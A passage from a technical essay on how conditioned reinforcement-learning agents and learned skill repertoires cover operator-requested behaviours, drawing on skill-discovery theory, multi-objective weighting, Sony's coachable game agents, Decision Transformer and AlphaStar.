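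The theorem does not apply to the football team or the racing car, because their designers wrote the rewards. It also assumes an idealised learner with separate parameters for each skill. A real network uses the same weights for all its skills and may be unable to represent some policies, which could leave holes in the polytope. Eysenbach and colleagues did not establish whether real systems learn fewer skills than the limit allows.

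Another weakness is that the limit grows with the number of states in the world. A simulator that records the positions and speeds of ten footballers has more states than any training run could visit, so a limit of one skill per state would hardly matter. However, the reason *stay* dropped out still applies in large worlds. The method favours policies that are easy to tell apart, but an operator may want one that is hard to distinguish from the others.

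### A good starting point and a poor menu

In the same paper, Eysenbach and colleagues also proved a result in favour of skill discovery. Suppose that the agent receives a reward after learning its skills and can then train further, moving from an initial occupancy distribution ρ to a new one, ρ*. Its total loss is D(ρ* ‖ ρ) plus its regret, which is how far the return of ρ* falls short of the best possible return. If an opponent chooses the reward to make this loss as large as possible, the best starting point is ρ̄, the average of the skills.

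In the three-place world, the average is a 50–50 mixture of *go left* and *go right*, and the furthest corners are 0.9 bits from it. An agent that started from *stay* would have to move 1.43 bits to reach *go left*. *Stay*, which no label produces, is 0.74 bits from the average. Further training from the average can therefore reach this missing policy with a smaller move than either skill requires.

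The result of Eysenbach and colleagues assumes a learner that can move directly to any achievable occupancy distribution. They describe this model as somewhat unrealistic, because real training adjusts a network's weights, and the effect of each adjustment on the states visited has to be found by trial. The theorem is also about retraining, whereas an operator who can only set *z* has to take the skills as they are. A repertoire can therefore be excellent preparation for further learning and still give the operator a poor set of behaviours to choose from.

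*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) analysed a learned repertoire directly, in a setting where the agent is given a reward for each state and uses whichever skill earns most. It showed that in a finite world, if the rewards are independent random numbers with a mean of zero and no state is treated differently from the others, the best skill earns on average at least about half the mutual information, measured in nats (1 bit is about 0.69 nats).

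For *go left* and *go right*, the guarantee is 0.31. The actual average is 0.88, so the guarantee is true but loose. Adding *stay* to the menu would raise the average to 0.99 but lower the mutual information. More mutual information therefore doesn't always mean a better menu. Ji and colleagues give a similar counterexample that compares two starting states.

The guarantee fails completely in two cases that matter for real systems. The first is a world with continuous states, such as positions and joint angles. Ji and colleagues show that an agent there can have an unlimited number of perfectly distinguishable skills that all stay within a tiny region. Any reward that varies smoothly from place to place is then nearly the same for all of them. The second is when the rewards people care about are concentrated on a few features of the world. The mutual information can then be arbitrarily large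 while choosing among the skills gains almost no reward. This case applies to a football manager, who cares about a few matters such as fouls and wings, because nothing in the objective directs training towards them.

### How far better methods have widened coverage

Experiments had shown this problem in practice by 2020. Campos, Trott and colleagues (2020), in *Explore, Discover and Learn*, traced it to the discriminator's reward. If the discriminator is perfect, the agent receives a reward of log N in a state that only one of N equally likely skills visits, which is about 3.9 with 50 skills. It receives no reward for reaching a state that no skill has visited, because the discriminator can do no better than chance there.

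Campos and colleagues tested this in a simulated maze with narrow passages. Existing methods produced skills that mostly visited different parts of the first room and together reached no further than a network with random weights. Campos and colleagues therefore separated exploration from skill learning. Their method first obtains a collection of states to cover, then trains a network to assign a skill to each region of that collection, and finally trains the policy to visit the region assigned to each skill. The new skills spread through the maze. But the method needs a source of states from beyond the first room, which can be a person who knows the maze, recorded data or a separate exploration program. This source largely determines which parts of the maze the skills cover. Campos and colleagues count this as an advantage, because users can restrict the skills to states of interest by supplying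 only those states.

Exploring further does not by itself make the skills more varied in ways a person would notice. The mutual information objective stays the same if every distance is stretched or shrunk, so a four-legged robot that bends one knee slightly more under each label can satisfy it as well as one that walks off in different directions, and the bending is easier to learn. Park, Choi and colleagues (2022) found in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* that the method of *Diversity Is All You Need*, used with continuous skills, taught a simulated ant to strike various poses on the spot. Earlier work had often obtained walking by letting the discriminator see only the robot's position, which is a hint from the designer about what should vary.

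Park and colleagues replaced the discriminator with a reward for distance:

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

The network φ turns each state into a short list of numbers, which serve as coordinates. The agent earns reward for moving through these coordinates in a given direction *z*. A constraint prevents φ from exaggerating the distances between states, so the agent can move far in these coordinates only by changing its actual state a lot. An ant trained this way learned to travel long distances in many directions.

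The next difficulty was how to define distance. A simulated robot arm can change its state a great deal by waving its gripper around without ever touching the object on the table. Park, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, observed this with both the 2022 method and the older discriminator method. They made distance larger for changes that are harder to achieve, judging difficulty by how rare a change is under the current skills. As the arm masters a movement, the reward for it shrinks, and training shifts to changes that are still hard to achieve. The arm learned to push the object in many directions, even though the reward did not single out the object.

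The most widely discussed method of this kind measures distance in time. Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, define the distance between two states as the smallest number of steps needed to get from one to the other. This works even when the state is a camera image, where differences between pixels are a poor measure of distance. They compared METRA with 11 earlier methods on five simulated robots and tasks. Only METRA found varied ways of moving for a four-legged robot and a humanoid that saw the world through images of 64 by 64 pixels. The floors were coloured so that these robots could work out where they were. When a second program learned new tasks by choosing among the frozen skills, METRA's skills gave the best or nearly the best results on all five.

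These large gains in coverage rule out the strongest reading of premise 3, that unsupervised repertoires are always trivial. METRA achieves them by deliberately covering only the few directions in which states lie furthest apart in time. For a running robot, it covers every direction across the floor but not every pose of the legs.

Researchers disagree about why METRA works. Park, Rybkin and Levine attribute the failures of earlier methods to their use of mutual information. Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) show in *Can a MISL Fly?* that METRA learns its map by approximately maximising mutual information, and that its policy reward amounts to mutual information plus an exploration bonus. A simpler method based on this analysis performed about as well on six tasks. If they are right, the older objective mainly lacked an incentive to explore. On either account, coverage improved when designers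 changed what training rewarded.

Later work found more behaviours that METRA misses:

- *High-dimensional movement.* According to *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025), METRA failed on a demanding humanoid control problem unless the researchers supplied recorded data or restricted the variables it had to vary.
- *Slow movement.* *Divide, Discover, Deploy* (2025) points out that the objective favours skills that move as fast as possible, which a user may not want.
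- *Repetitive movement.* The rewards over an episode add up to (φ(last state) − φ(first state)) · z, so only the two ends count. If a robot observes its own body but not its place in the room, a motion that returns to its starting pose earns nothing, as *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) reports.

Recent methods mostly deal with such gaps by adding knowledge of what people want. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) describes a line of work that adds prior knowledge to the distance-based methods, including knowledge of which changes of state are desirable. Wayfarer, an agent from *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), keeps revising its skills while it pursues its task instead of building them in a separate phase, so the task influences which skills it has. Both approaches make a repertoire more useful by making it less general. They also suggest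 that a learner cannot infer from a measure of difference alone which differences an operator will care about.

### Weights that never pick the balanced strategy

Designers who write the rewards themselves can aim directly at what operators want, but the way they combine the rewards can leave gaps too. In the racing and combat games, the condition sets the weights in a sum of style rewards, and several of the football team's parameters also scale a reward. Suppose a team has three strategies, which earn these scores for attack and defence in every match:

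| Strategy | Attack | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

The operator sets a weight *w* between 0 and 1 on attack, which leaves 1 − *w* for defence. A then earns 10*w*, B earns 10(1 − *w*), and C earns 4 whatever the weight. The totals for A and B always add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more, and C is never the best strategy. A network trained perfectly on every weight would therefore learn A and B but not C. Raising *w* from 0 to 1 would switch the team from B to A at the halfway point.

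A defender of the slider can reply that the operator loses nothing, because a team that alternates between A and B averages (5, 5), which beats C on both objectives. Both positions appear in the literature on multi-objective reinforcement learning. *In Search for Architectures and Loss Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists as a limitation that weighted sums cannot recover the concave regions of the Pareto front, the set of results where no policy can do better on one objective without doing worse on another. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves that weighted sums can find every Pareto-optimal policy if policies may randomise.

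The two statements are compatible because whether C is on the front depends on whether policies can be mixed. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the average scores policies can achieve form a convex polytope. Mixing policies fills in any dent between two corners. C sits in the dent between A and B, so it is no longer on the front once mixtures are allowed. If the team has to play the same fixed strategy in every match, the dent remains, and C is a legitimate choice that no weight can select.

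Even with mixtures, the slider gives the operator little control over the balance. At w = 1/2, strategies A and B and all their mixtures earn 5, so a network trained at that weight might attack in every match instead of mixing the two strategies evenly.

A more serious problem with the reply is that (5, 5) is only an average. Every match the alternating team plays ends at (10, 0) or (0, 10), so a manager who wants a balanced match wants C. *gTLO* (2022), which develops a method for non-linear preferences, distinguishes scoring the average result from averaging the scores of individual results. Suppose the score for balance is the lower of the two numbers. Scoring the average result gives 5 for alternating and 4 for C, while scoring each match and then averaging gives 0 for alternating and 4 for C. Similarly, an agent in the three-place world that goes left or right on a coin toss spends equal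 time on both sides on average, but in each episode it ends up on one side for good.

Replacing the weighted sum with a more elaborate formula does not help if the formula is still applied to averages. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) discusses scoring a policy by its worst objective, and *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a broader class of formulas that can express fairness or an aversion to risk. Earlier methods for that class needed far more experience than ordinary reinforcement learning, and the second paper proves that its method removes this disadvantage. Taking the lower of two averages is a formula in this class, and it gives alternating a higher score than C.

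A threshold or a target can select C if the reward applies it to each match before averaging. Suppose the team earns one point for every match in which both scores are at least 4. C then earns a point every time, while A, B and any mixture of them earn nothing. If the team instead loses a point for every unit by which either score differs from a target of 4, C loses nothing, while A, B and their mixtures lose 10 points a match.

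The best policies still lie at corners under such a reward. The threshold adds a third quantity, the share of matches that are balanced, which is 0 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C. With weights of 0.5 on attack, 0.5 on defence and 2 on balance, A and B each earn 5 and C earns 6. C, which was in a dent in two dimensions, is a corner in three. A weighted sum can therefore pick a balanced strategy if balance is one of the weighted quantities. The training program also has to keep running totals of both scores and include them in the state, because a reward that depends only on the latest step cannot measure balance over a whole match.

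Some existing systems already use targets. The football team's Spacing parameter sets a distance for the players to keep, so a middle value means medium spacing, not a compromise between bunching together and spreading out. The walking humanoid's step length works the same way. How often real strategies trade off like A, B and C is an empirical question. Designers who see a slider jump from one extreme to the other can add a target for what lies between, but they have to notice the gap and retrain the network, and a target covers only the quantity it measures. For example, a team with an adjustable target for attack and defence still has no setting for swapping wings every five minutes.

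## Whether a condition can produce behaviour that was never practised

An operator can often set conditions that were not used in training, such as two styles at once, or a score higher than any in the data. If these bring out useful new behaviour, gaps in the repertoire matter less. Experiments contradict the strictest version of the argument, which holds that a condition can only select behaviours that the agent already produced, and earned reward for, during training. They also show that untrained conditions are much less dependable than trained ones.

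### Practised, rewarded, reachable and reliable

The strict claim runs together four properties that a behaviour can have:

- *Practised:* the agent did it during training, often enough to affect the weights.
- *Rewarded:* the training reward favoured it over the alternatives under some condition that training used.
- *Reachable:* some allowed condition brings it out of the finished network.
- *Reliable:* that condition brings it out consistently, including in new situations and in networks trained afresh by the same method.

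A behaviour can be practised, rewarded, reachable or reliable without being all four. A simulated robot learning to walk falls over thousands of times without being rewarded for it, and may end up with no setting that makes it fall. A reward may favour goals from corner kicks, but a team that never scores one in training has no such goal to learn from. A slider position may produce good spacing against one opponent and poor spacing against another, so good spacing is reachable but not reliable.

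According to the strict claim, every reachable behaviour was both practised and rewarded. Testing this requires giving the network a condition that training did not use and measuring what the network does. The measurement is needed because a new condition may bring out an old behaviour.

### How Sony trained its combat agent

The Sony project on coachable agents, released in July 2026, includes several tests of this kind. In Horizon Forbidden West, the player's character fights machines with a spear, traps and weapons that fire different kinds of ammunition. Capobianco and colleagues gave the agent a task reward for damaging the enemy, with large penalties for dying or leaving the area. They added 18 style rewards, each with an adjustable weight. One rewards fighting with the spear, one rewards traps, six reward particular weapons, and three reward removing particular kinds of parts from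 the enemy. The other seven concern elements such as fire, frost and acid, which put an enemy into a special state. These mainly reward damage done while the enemy is in the requested state.

Before each training battle, the program set the 18 weights in one of three ways. In 87 percent of battles, it picked one style, gave it a random weight and set the other 17 weights to zero. In 10 percent, it drew all 18 weights at random, and in the remaining 3 percent, it set them all to zero. Each battle was against a single enemy, drawn from 19 kinds, at one of three locations.

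The main evaluation covered 20 requests: the 18 styles, a default with no style, and a request to avoid the Skykiller, the weapon the agent favours when no style is requested. Capobianco and colleagues trained five networks separately and ran each one ten times per request against each of 19 enemies at each of 3 locations, for a total of 57,000 battles. For most styles, they measured adherence as the share of the agent's damage that it dealt in the requested way. This share was at least 0.98 for every weapon and for traps, and 0.90 for the spear. For elements it ranged from 0.41 for shock to 0.85 for frost. The agent won 83 percent of battles when asked to use the spear and nearly all of them under most other requests.

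These results for trained conditions show that one network can learn many styles and produce most of them reliably. They are the baseline for judging the network's behaviour under untrained conditions.

### Two styles at once

A small formula shows why training on one style at a time leaves pairs of styles open. Suppose the network's preference for some action depends on two style weights like this:

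f(z₁, z₂) = a + bz₁ + cz₂ + dz₁z₂

If at least one of the two weights is zero in every training battle, the last term is always zero. Training can then determine *a*, *b* and *c*, but every value of *d* fits the training battles equally well. The network's response to both requests at once therefore depends on a value that training did not set. The effects of the two requests add up if *d* = 0, but each request cancels the effect of the other if *d* is large and negative.

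The Sony agent's training was slightly more informative than this, because the battles with 18 random weights give some information about how styles interact. But these battles almost never involve only two styles, since the other 16 weights would all have to be near zero. Capobianco and colleagues estimate the chance of that at about 10⁻¹⁶.

The test covered 16 pairs, each combining a weapon or traps with an element that its ammunition can produce. The requested weapon (or traps) ranked first in 15 pairs and the requested element in 12. In the remaining cases, they ranked second. The agent won 88 to 98 percent of battles, depending on the pair.

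The damage figures in the paper's appendix show how much of this was new. In nine of the 16 pairs, one of the two requests alone was enough to make both the requested weapon and the requested element rank first for damage. When asked only for shock, for example, the agent did most of its damage with the weapon in the shock pair, a gauntlet called Ancestor's Return. All nine pairs succeeded in full, but they hardly test the strict claim. The other seven pairs required a combination that neither request had produced alone. In two of them, the requested weapon and element both ranked first. In the other five, one ranked first and the other second, sometimes by a narrow margin.

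One of the two successes is a clear case of recombination. The Corrosive Blastsling, a weapon, can fire acid, water or adhesive bombs, and adhesive slows the enemy. The table gives the average damage per battle. The enemies' average health was 2,747.

| Request | Damage done with the Blastsling | Damage done while the enemy was slowed |
|---|---|---|
| Blastsling only | 2,514 | 22 |
| Adhesive only | 2 | 1,870 |
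| Both | 1,218 | 1,022 |

When asked for the Blastsling, the agent mostly relied on acid. When asked for adhesive, it slowed the enemy and then did nearly all its damage with other weapons. It did a lot of damage in both ways only when asked for both. Random exploration may have produced a few such fights in training, so this doesn't prove that the agent had never done anything similar, but training never used the pair as a condition.

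The strict claim is therefore wrong, because a condition can produce behaviour that was never practised, though less reliably. Full success dropped from nine out of nine pairs to two out of seven when the pair required new behaviour. Most of the partial failures still moved in the requested direction. For example, adding a request for acid to a request for the Sun Scourge, a bow, raised damage to corroding enemies from 223 to 950, just short of the 972 done to frozen ones.

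### New enemies and changes in mid-fight

Capobianco and colleagues also kept the requests ordinary and changed the situation. They tested the agent against three kinds of enemy that it had never fought:

| Enemy | In training? | Adherence | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thunderjaw | Yes | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Specter Prime | Yes | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Stormbird | No | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Tremortusk | No | 0.76 | 0.88 |
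| Dreadwing | No | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Two Thunderjaws | No | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Two Specter Primes | No | 0.74 | 0.33 |

Unlike the 19 training enemies, the Dreadwing can fly. The agent beats it 95 percent of the time, which shows that a style can carry over to a situation the agent has not practised in. A network that had only stored 18 routines for 19 opponents would probably not have managed this.

The battles against two enemies are harder to interpret. Two Thunderjaws would be a tougher fight than one even for an agent that had trained against pairs, and the paper has no such agent for comparison, so the low win rates can't be attributed to unfamiliarity alone. Adherence dropped only a little while the win rate collapsed. The agent kept fighting in the requested style as it lost, so an operator who watched only the adherence score would see little sign of trouble.

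Switching styles during a fight seems to be another step outside training, because the request stayed fixed throughout each training battle. In the systematic test, Capobianco and colleagues changed the requested weapon when the enemy's health fell below half, for every pair of the six weapons. The agent switched weapons in under a second, and each weapon did roughly half the damage.

Two features of the training make this less surprising. First, the network chooses each action from the current state, a short history and the current request, so it doesn't need to have followed the new request from the start. It only needs to handle a half-beaten enemy under that request, a situation that came up in ordinary training. Second, the training program reused every recorded step under other style requests, so states reached with one weapon were paired with requests for another even though the agent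 never practised a switch.

### A slider's positions between 0 and 1

A policy can be tested outside its trained conditions by combining two styles or by setting a parameter between trained values. In *Complex Instruction Following with Diverse Style Policies in Football Games*, Sun and colleagues varied four of the football team's continuous parameters one at a time, keeping the others at a baseline. Each parameter took 20 values between 0 and 1, spaced 0.05 apart. At each value, the team played 1,000 matches against the same opponent network, which played in random styles, for a total of 80,000 matches with one trained policy. The match statistic attached to each parameter changed smoothly and almost linearly with it.

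Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that the policy interpolates well. But training drew these parameters from the same range, 0 to 1, and the paper mentions no values held back for testing. Training may never have used a setting of exactly 0.35, but it almost certainly used settings very close to it. The sweep is good evidence that an operator can adjust the team finely within the trained range, but weak evidence about untrained settings, because none of the 20 values was far from a trained one.

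The difference between interpolation and extrapolation matters because many curves can fit the same training values. Suppose a team trained only at z = 0 and z = 1 makes 4 passes a minute at 0 and 8 at 1. The curves 4 + 4z and 4 + 4z² both fit perfectly, but they give 6 and 5 passes at z = 0.5, and 12 and 20 at z = 2. Training at many values between 0 and 1 would settle which is right at 0.5 for any reasonably smooth network, but not at 2. A stricter test of interpolation would leave the values from 0.4 to 0.6 out of training and then test the team at 0.5.

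Averages over 1,000 matches can also hide how a team reaches an intermediate value. If the team played one way in some matches and another way in the rest, and the slider changed only the proportion of each, the average would still follow a straight line.

In some of the racing experiments, Sony's designers handled the edges of the test range by training on weights beyond it. Capobianco and colleagues warn that run-time control is reliable only while the settings stay within the regions that training covered.

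### Asking for a score

Some policies take a desired score as their condition, and the possible effects of an unusual request on them can be worked out mathematically. They belong to offline reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes and makes no attempts of its own. In training, the network simply predicts the recorded action from the state and the score that the episode went on to earn. At run time, an operator enters a high score and hopes the network will choose actions that earn it. *RvS* (2021) describes a family of such methods, some conditioned on a goal and others on the average reward over the remaining steps.

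The best-known example is Decision Transformer, introduced in 2021, which uses the kind of network behind large language models. Its input is a recent sequence of states, actions and "returns-to-go", meaning the reward still to be collected. The operator sets the initial return-to-go, and after each step the program subtracts the reward just received, so a target of 100 points becomes 70 once the agent has collected 30.

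Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out what such a network learns with unlimited data and a perfect fit. If β is the policy that produced the recordings and *g* is the requested score, then

π(a|s,g) = β(a|s) × P(g|s,a) / P(g|s)

where P(g|s,a) is the probability that a recorded episode ended with score *g* after action *a* in state *s*, and P(g|s) is the same probability averaged over the actions. The request re-weights the recorded behaviour in favour of actions that led to the requested score.

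Suppose, using invented numbers, that a recorded football team near the penalty area shot 10 percent of the time and passed 90 percent. It scored exactly three goals in 40 percent of the matches where it shot and 5 percent of those where it passed. For a request of three goals, shooting gets a weight of 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 and passing gets 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, so the policy shoots with probability 0.04/0.085, or 47 percent. An action that the recorded team never took in that situation has β = 0, so the policy never takes it, whatever score is requested. For single actions, the strict claim is therefore a theorem about this idealised learner. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the corresponding formula for requests that combine several scores, such as one for attack and one for defence, so the claim holds there too.

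If the requested score never occurred, P(g|s) is zero, so the formula divides zero by zero and the data do not define a policy.

Even a score that appears in the data may be a poor target when outcomes depend partly on chance. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example with two actions, recorded equally often. To use illustrative numbers, suppose the first action always scores 0.9, while the second scores 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. A policy conditioned on a score of 1 always chooses the second action, because only that action ever scored 1. It therefore averages 0.1, although the first action would have scored 0.9.

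They also proved when the method does work. Let *H* be the number of steps in an episode, with rewards between 0 and 1 at each step. Let ε be a limit on how often a step turns out differently from usual, and α the smallest share of recorded episodes, from any starting state, that earned the requested score. If the program reduces the request by the rewards received, as above, the average result falls short of the request by at most

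ε(1/α + 2)H²

If the environment has no randomness, ε is zero and the policy achieves the requested score, provided that score occurs in the data. But good scores can be extremely rare in the data. In one of the paper's examples, also without randomness, learning to prefer the better first action takes on the order of 10^(H/2) recorded episodes, where H is the number of steps, or about ten billion episodes for 20 steps.

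### Joining two halves of a route

An agent might produce a new route by joining pieces of old ones. Suppose some recorded episodes go from the start to a junction and then take the wrong turn, while others begin elsewhere, reach the same junction and take the correct turn to the goal. All the steps from the start to the goal are in the data, but no single episode contains them all.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that conditioning on a score does not, in general, find a route that joins parts of different episodes. No recorded episode from the start reached the goal, so the behaviour conditioned on the goal's reward is undefined there. They also tested whether real networks could still find the route, using a simulated point that moves around a wall. In an easy version, the recorded episodes from the start all happened to lead towards places where other episodes showed the way to the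 goal. A simple network that used only the current state did well. Decision Transformer failed because it also used the history, and every recorded history from the start continued past the turning towards the goal. In a harder version, some episodes from the start went in another direction, and the simple network failed too. Brandfonbrener and colleagues conclude that it had succeeded in the easy version by following the recorded behaviour, rather than the request, until it reached a place where the request was informative.

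Methods that learn values can do better at this. They estimate how good each state is from the reward of the next step plus the estimated value of the state after it, so across episodes the value of the goal spreads back through the junction to the start. When this works, the policy follows a whole route that nobody recorded, under an ordinary trained objective. Even the repertoire can therefore sometimes include a behaviour that was never practised in full. The Sony agents also learned values this way, which may be one reason they handled combinations fairly well.

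### Asking for more than the data contain

People who use score-conditioned policies often want a better result than any in the recordings, and the obvious approach is to request a higher score. Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022) tested this on simulated walking, hopping and running robots in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. The robots' scores usually rose with the requested score up to about the best recorded score, then stopped improving or got worse, when ideally they would have kept rising in proportion to the request.

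The simple network of *RvS* could fail badly. When it was trained on mostly poor recordings of the running "half cheetah" and asked for an expert's score, it scored −0.4 on a scale where random actions earn about 0 and an expert about 100. Decision Transformer scored 34.5 with the same recordings and request. In tests on a walking robot, Decision Transformer's performance stayed roughly level however far the request exceeded the best recorded score.

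Nguyen and colleagues suspected that Decision Transformer appeared robust because it was ignoring the requested score. It receives states and requested scores as separate items, so it can learn to give the scores little weight. They tested this by merging each score with its state into a single item, so that the network couldn't easily ignore the score alone. The modified network followed the request closely, and its performance fell quickly once the request went beyond the data. The original network had coped with impossible requests because they had little effect on its behaviour. This is safer for an operator than a collapse in performance, but it gives the operator little control over what the network does.

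Nguyen and colleagues then trained the simple network with the stated score for the best 5 percent of recorded episodes raised to at least the highest in the data, and penalised it for choosing actions that differed from the recorded ones. They also gave high-scoring episodes more weight, but this alone did not prevent the collapse. With both the weighting and the penalty, the half cheetah's score rose from −0.4 to 40.4. The network had learned to respond to an impossible request as if it were a request for the best recorded behaviour. They consider it an open question whether any method can achieve strong performance beyond the data.

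### What an untrained condition means

When the best recorded episode earned 100 points, a request for 200 could reasonably mean "do whatever earned 100", "keep changing behaviour in the same direction as between 50 and 100", or "ignore this request, because it is a mistake". The recordings are consistent with all three readings. Nguyen and colleagues chose the first and trained the network to follow it, so requests above 100 were no longer untrained conditions.

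The Sony agent's case is different because its designers had written a formula that gives a reward for every mixture of style weights. The formula defines what a good response to "Blastsling and adhesive" would earn, but training almost never sampled that pair. Because training so rarely corrected the network's response to the pair, the response came from what the network had learned about each style separately. Unsupervised skill discovery uses arbitrary skill numbers and has no formula that defines what a blend of two skills should do.

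The strict claim therefore needs correcting, because conditions can recombine and interpolate what training shaped, and can bring out behaviour that the agent never practised as a whole. But training does not determine what the network should do with a condition absent from training, and nothing checks the result at run time. Premise 2 still holds, since training shapes every behaviour a condition can produce, though less directly than the strict claim implies. Premise 3 is somewhat weaker, because coverage extends beyond the repertoire to combinations of its parts.

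How much combining learned strategies helps an operator depends on whether the repertoire contains the parts of the desired behaviour. A football manager with settings for deep defending and short passing may well get a team that does both, even if training never paired them. But no mixture of *press*, *sit deep* and *keep the ball* is likely to make the team swap wings every five minutes. Even when the parts exist, the operator has to try the combination to find out whether it works. It took new battles to learn that adhesive with the Blastsling succeeded and shock with traps fell short.

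## What a strategy label leaves open about how it is carried out

Even when Sony's combat agent does what an operator asks, it makes many choices the operator never mentioned. When asked to use traps, it still has to choose where to stand, when to heal and which trap to lay. According to the corrected Premise 4, a condition guarantees only the behaviour that training tied to that condition or to all conditions. How much this matters depends on what determines the remaining choices and whether the operator would object to the result.

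### Policies that fit a label equally well

In a system trained on rewards, the fit between a policy and a label *z* is the style reward that the policy can expect to earn:

S_z(π) = E[ r_style(s₀,a₀,z) + γr_style(s₁,a₁,z) + … ]

Two policies with the same S_z fit the label equally well. For a given policy π, the open part of the label is the set of all policies that match it on this measure:

O_z(π) = { π′ : S_z(π′) = S_z(π) }

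Training raises the sum of the style reward and the task reward, so between policies with equal style rewards, it favours the one with the higher task reward. If their task rewards are also equal, the outcome depends on the network's random starting weights and on what it happened to try during training. Imitation learning uses demonstrations in place of both rewards. All demonstrations with the same label fit it equally well, and the network reproduces whatever was common among them.

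Suppose the invented football team has three ways to *sit deep*. The style reward depends only on how close the defenders stay to their own goal, and the task reward depends only on goals.

| Way of defending | Style reward | Task reward | Fouls per match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block passes, clear the ball to the left | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Foul often, clear the ball to the left | 10 | 4 | 15 |
| Foul often, clear the ball to the right | 10 | 4 | 15 |

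Fouling breaks up attacks, so the team concedes less. Training therefore selects either fouling team over the clean one, and chance decides which way the team clears the ball. The manager doesn't care about the direction of clearances but would reject the fouling. The number of details a label leaves open is a poor guide to how much trouble it causes, because thousands of open details do no harm if the operator is indifferent to all of them, while a single one the operator cares about can make the label useless.

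The network's style reward can also fall below 10. A fourth team that defended slightly further forward, with a style reward of 9 and a task reward of 6, would total 15. Training would favour it over the other three, whose totals are 13 and 14.

### The effects of chance and of other styles

In the Sony project, a request for frost requires the enemy to be frozen when the damage is done, but leaves the choice of weapon open. Capobianco and colleagues trained five networks with identical rewards and different random seeds, and each favoured a different combination of weapons and ammunition once the enemy was in the requested state. The weapons a player gets after asking for frost therefore depend partly on chance, because they vary with which of the five networks the game ships with. Most players probably wouldn't mind, but a player who expected a bow might.

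The other styles in the training mix also affect execution. Capobianco and colleagues trained specialist agents on one style each and compared them with a general agent that learned all 18. When asked to remove canisters, the two agents followed the request about equally well, with the specialist removing 34 percent and the general agent 37 percent, but the specialist won 65 percent of its battles and the general agent won 96 percent. For shock, the specialist followed the request more closely, scoring 0.56 against the general agent's 0.41, but won 71 percent of its battles, while the general agent won 99 percent. In the other three styles tested, the specialists matched or slightly exceeded the general agent on adherence and won slightly more often.

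Capobianco and colleagues suggest that practising other styles can help the network represent and explore the game. If so, some of its skill at carrying out a canister request comes from training on requests that had nothing to do with canisters. An operator can't infer that skill from the label or the reward attached to it.

### Exploded parts, worn tyres and close racing

The machines in Horizon Forbidden West carry shields, weapons and canisters that a player can knock off. For each kind of part, the designers wrote a style that rewards damaging it and gives a much larger reward for removing it. Detached and destroyed parts earned the same reward, so the agent learned what Capobianco and colleagues call "a crude strategy" of using the Skykiller, whose explosive ammunition often removes several parts at once.

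Judged by the reward, this was a success, since the agent removed about twice as many parts as under other styles, but a player who wanted the parts intact would disagree. The reward probably favoured this crude method over careful shots, because explosives removed several parts at once and so earned more in total.

Another side effect of the same reward was that some fights against weak machines lasted too long. Removing a part earned the agent as much reward as dealing 1,000 points of damage, and the weakest machine, the Burrower, has only 95 points of health. The agent never lost to a Burrower, but 57 of 1,140 recorded battles against it reached the 20-minute time limit. Capobianco and colleagues attribute this to the agent chasing small machines in search of the perfect shot. Most players would want their companion to give up on the part and finish the fight.

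Designers can close such gaps if they foresee them before training. The trap style rewards the agent for trap damage and for luring the enemy into traps, and penalises it for standing near live ones. The extra terms make safe trapping part of the style. Nobody seems to have given the condition of removed parts the same forethought.

An unplanned behaviour can also be welcome. In the racing game, the tyre-saving style penalises wear, so a negative weight rewards wearing the tyres out. A car could do this in several ways, including hard braking and spinning its wheels, but the task reward still favours getting round the track. According to the main text of Capobianco and colleagues' paper, the car learned to drift, sliding its rear wheels through corners. They present this as an interesting new behaviour, and a player who likes drifting would be unlikely to mind that the request left the technique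 open.

The paper's appendix makes the drifting example less clear. It describes a separate drifting style with four weights, which reward or penalise how far the front and rear tyres slip sideways and lengthways. The designers trained it with a different car on a different track. If this version produced the drifting, they had rewarded something close to drifting itself, and we can learn little from the result about what happens when a reward leaves the technique open.

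The operator controls the car's aggressiveness by setting a sideways margin of up to 1 metre and a lengthways margin of up to 2 metres. Training penalised the car for coming closer than the margin to another car. The most aggressive setting, with both margins at zero, removes this penalty without specifying how to attack. The rest of the training reward determines what the car does at close quarters.

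In races with five cars, agents with smaller sideways margins gained more places when they started behind and defended better when they started in front, but they also collided more. A driver who wants bold overtaking without contact has no setting for it. This trade-off is weaker evidence of a gap than the exploded parts are, because a human driver told to race more aggressively might collide more too.

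### What AlphaStar's strategy input covered

AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, has a far richer strategy input. In 2019 it reached the game's highest league, with a rating above 99.8 percent of ranked human players. A game lasts about ten minutes and involves thousands of actions, each chosen from roughly 10²⁶ possibilities. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes a policy π(a|s,z) in which the condition z comes from a recorded human game. It lists the first 20 buildings and units the player made, in order, and records which units, buildings, upgrades and special effects appeared at any time in the game.

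The network first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games. It then trained by reinforcement learning, with two types of extra reward for following the condition:

- *The opening.* The program compared the requested build order with the actual one by edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one list into the other. If the request is "worker, worker, barracks" and the agent builds "worker, barracks", the distance is 1.
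- *The whole game.* The program compared the two records of what appeared by Hamming distance, the number of entries in which they differ.

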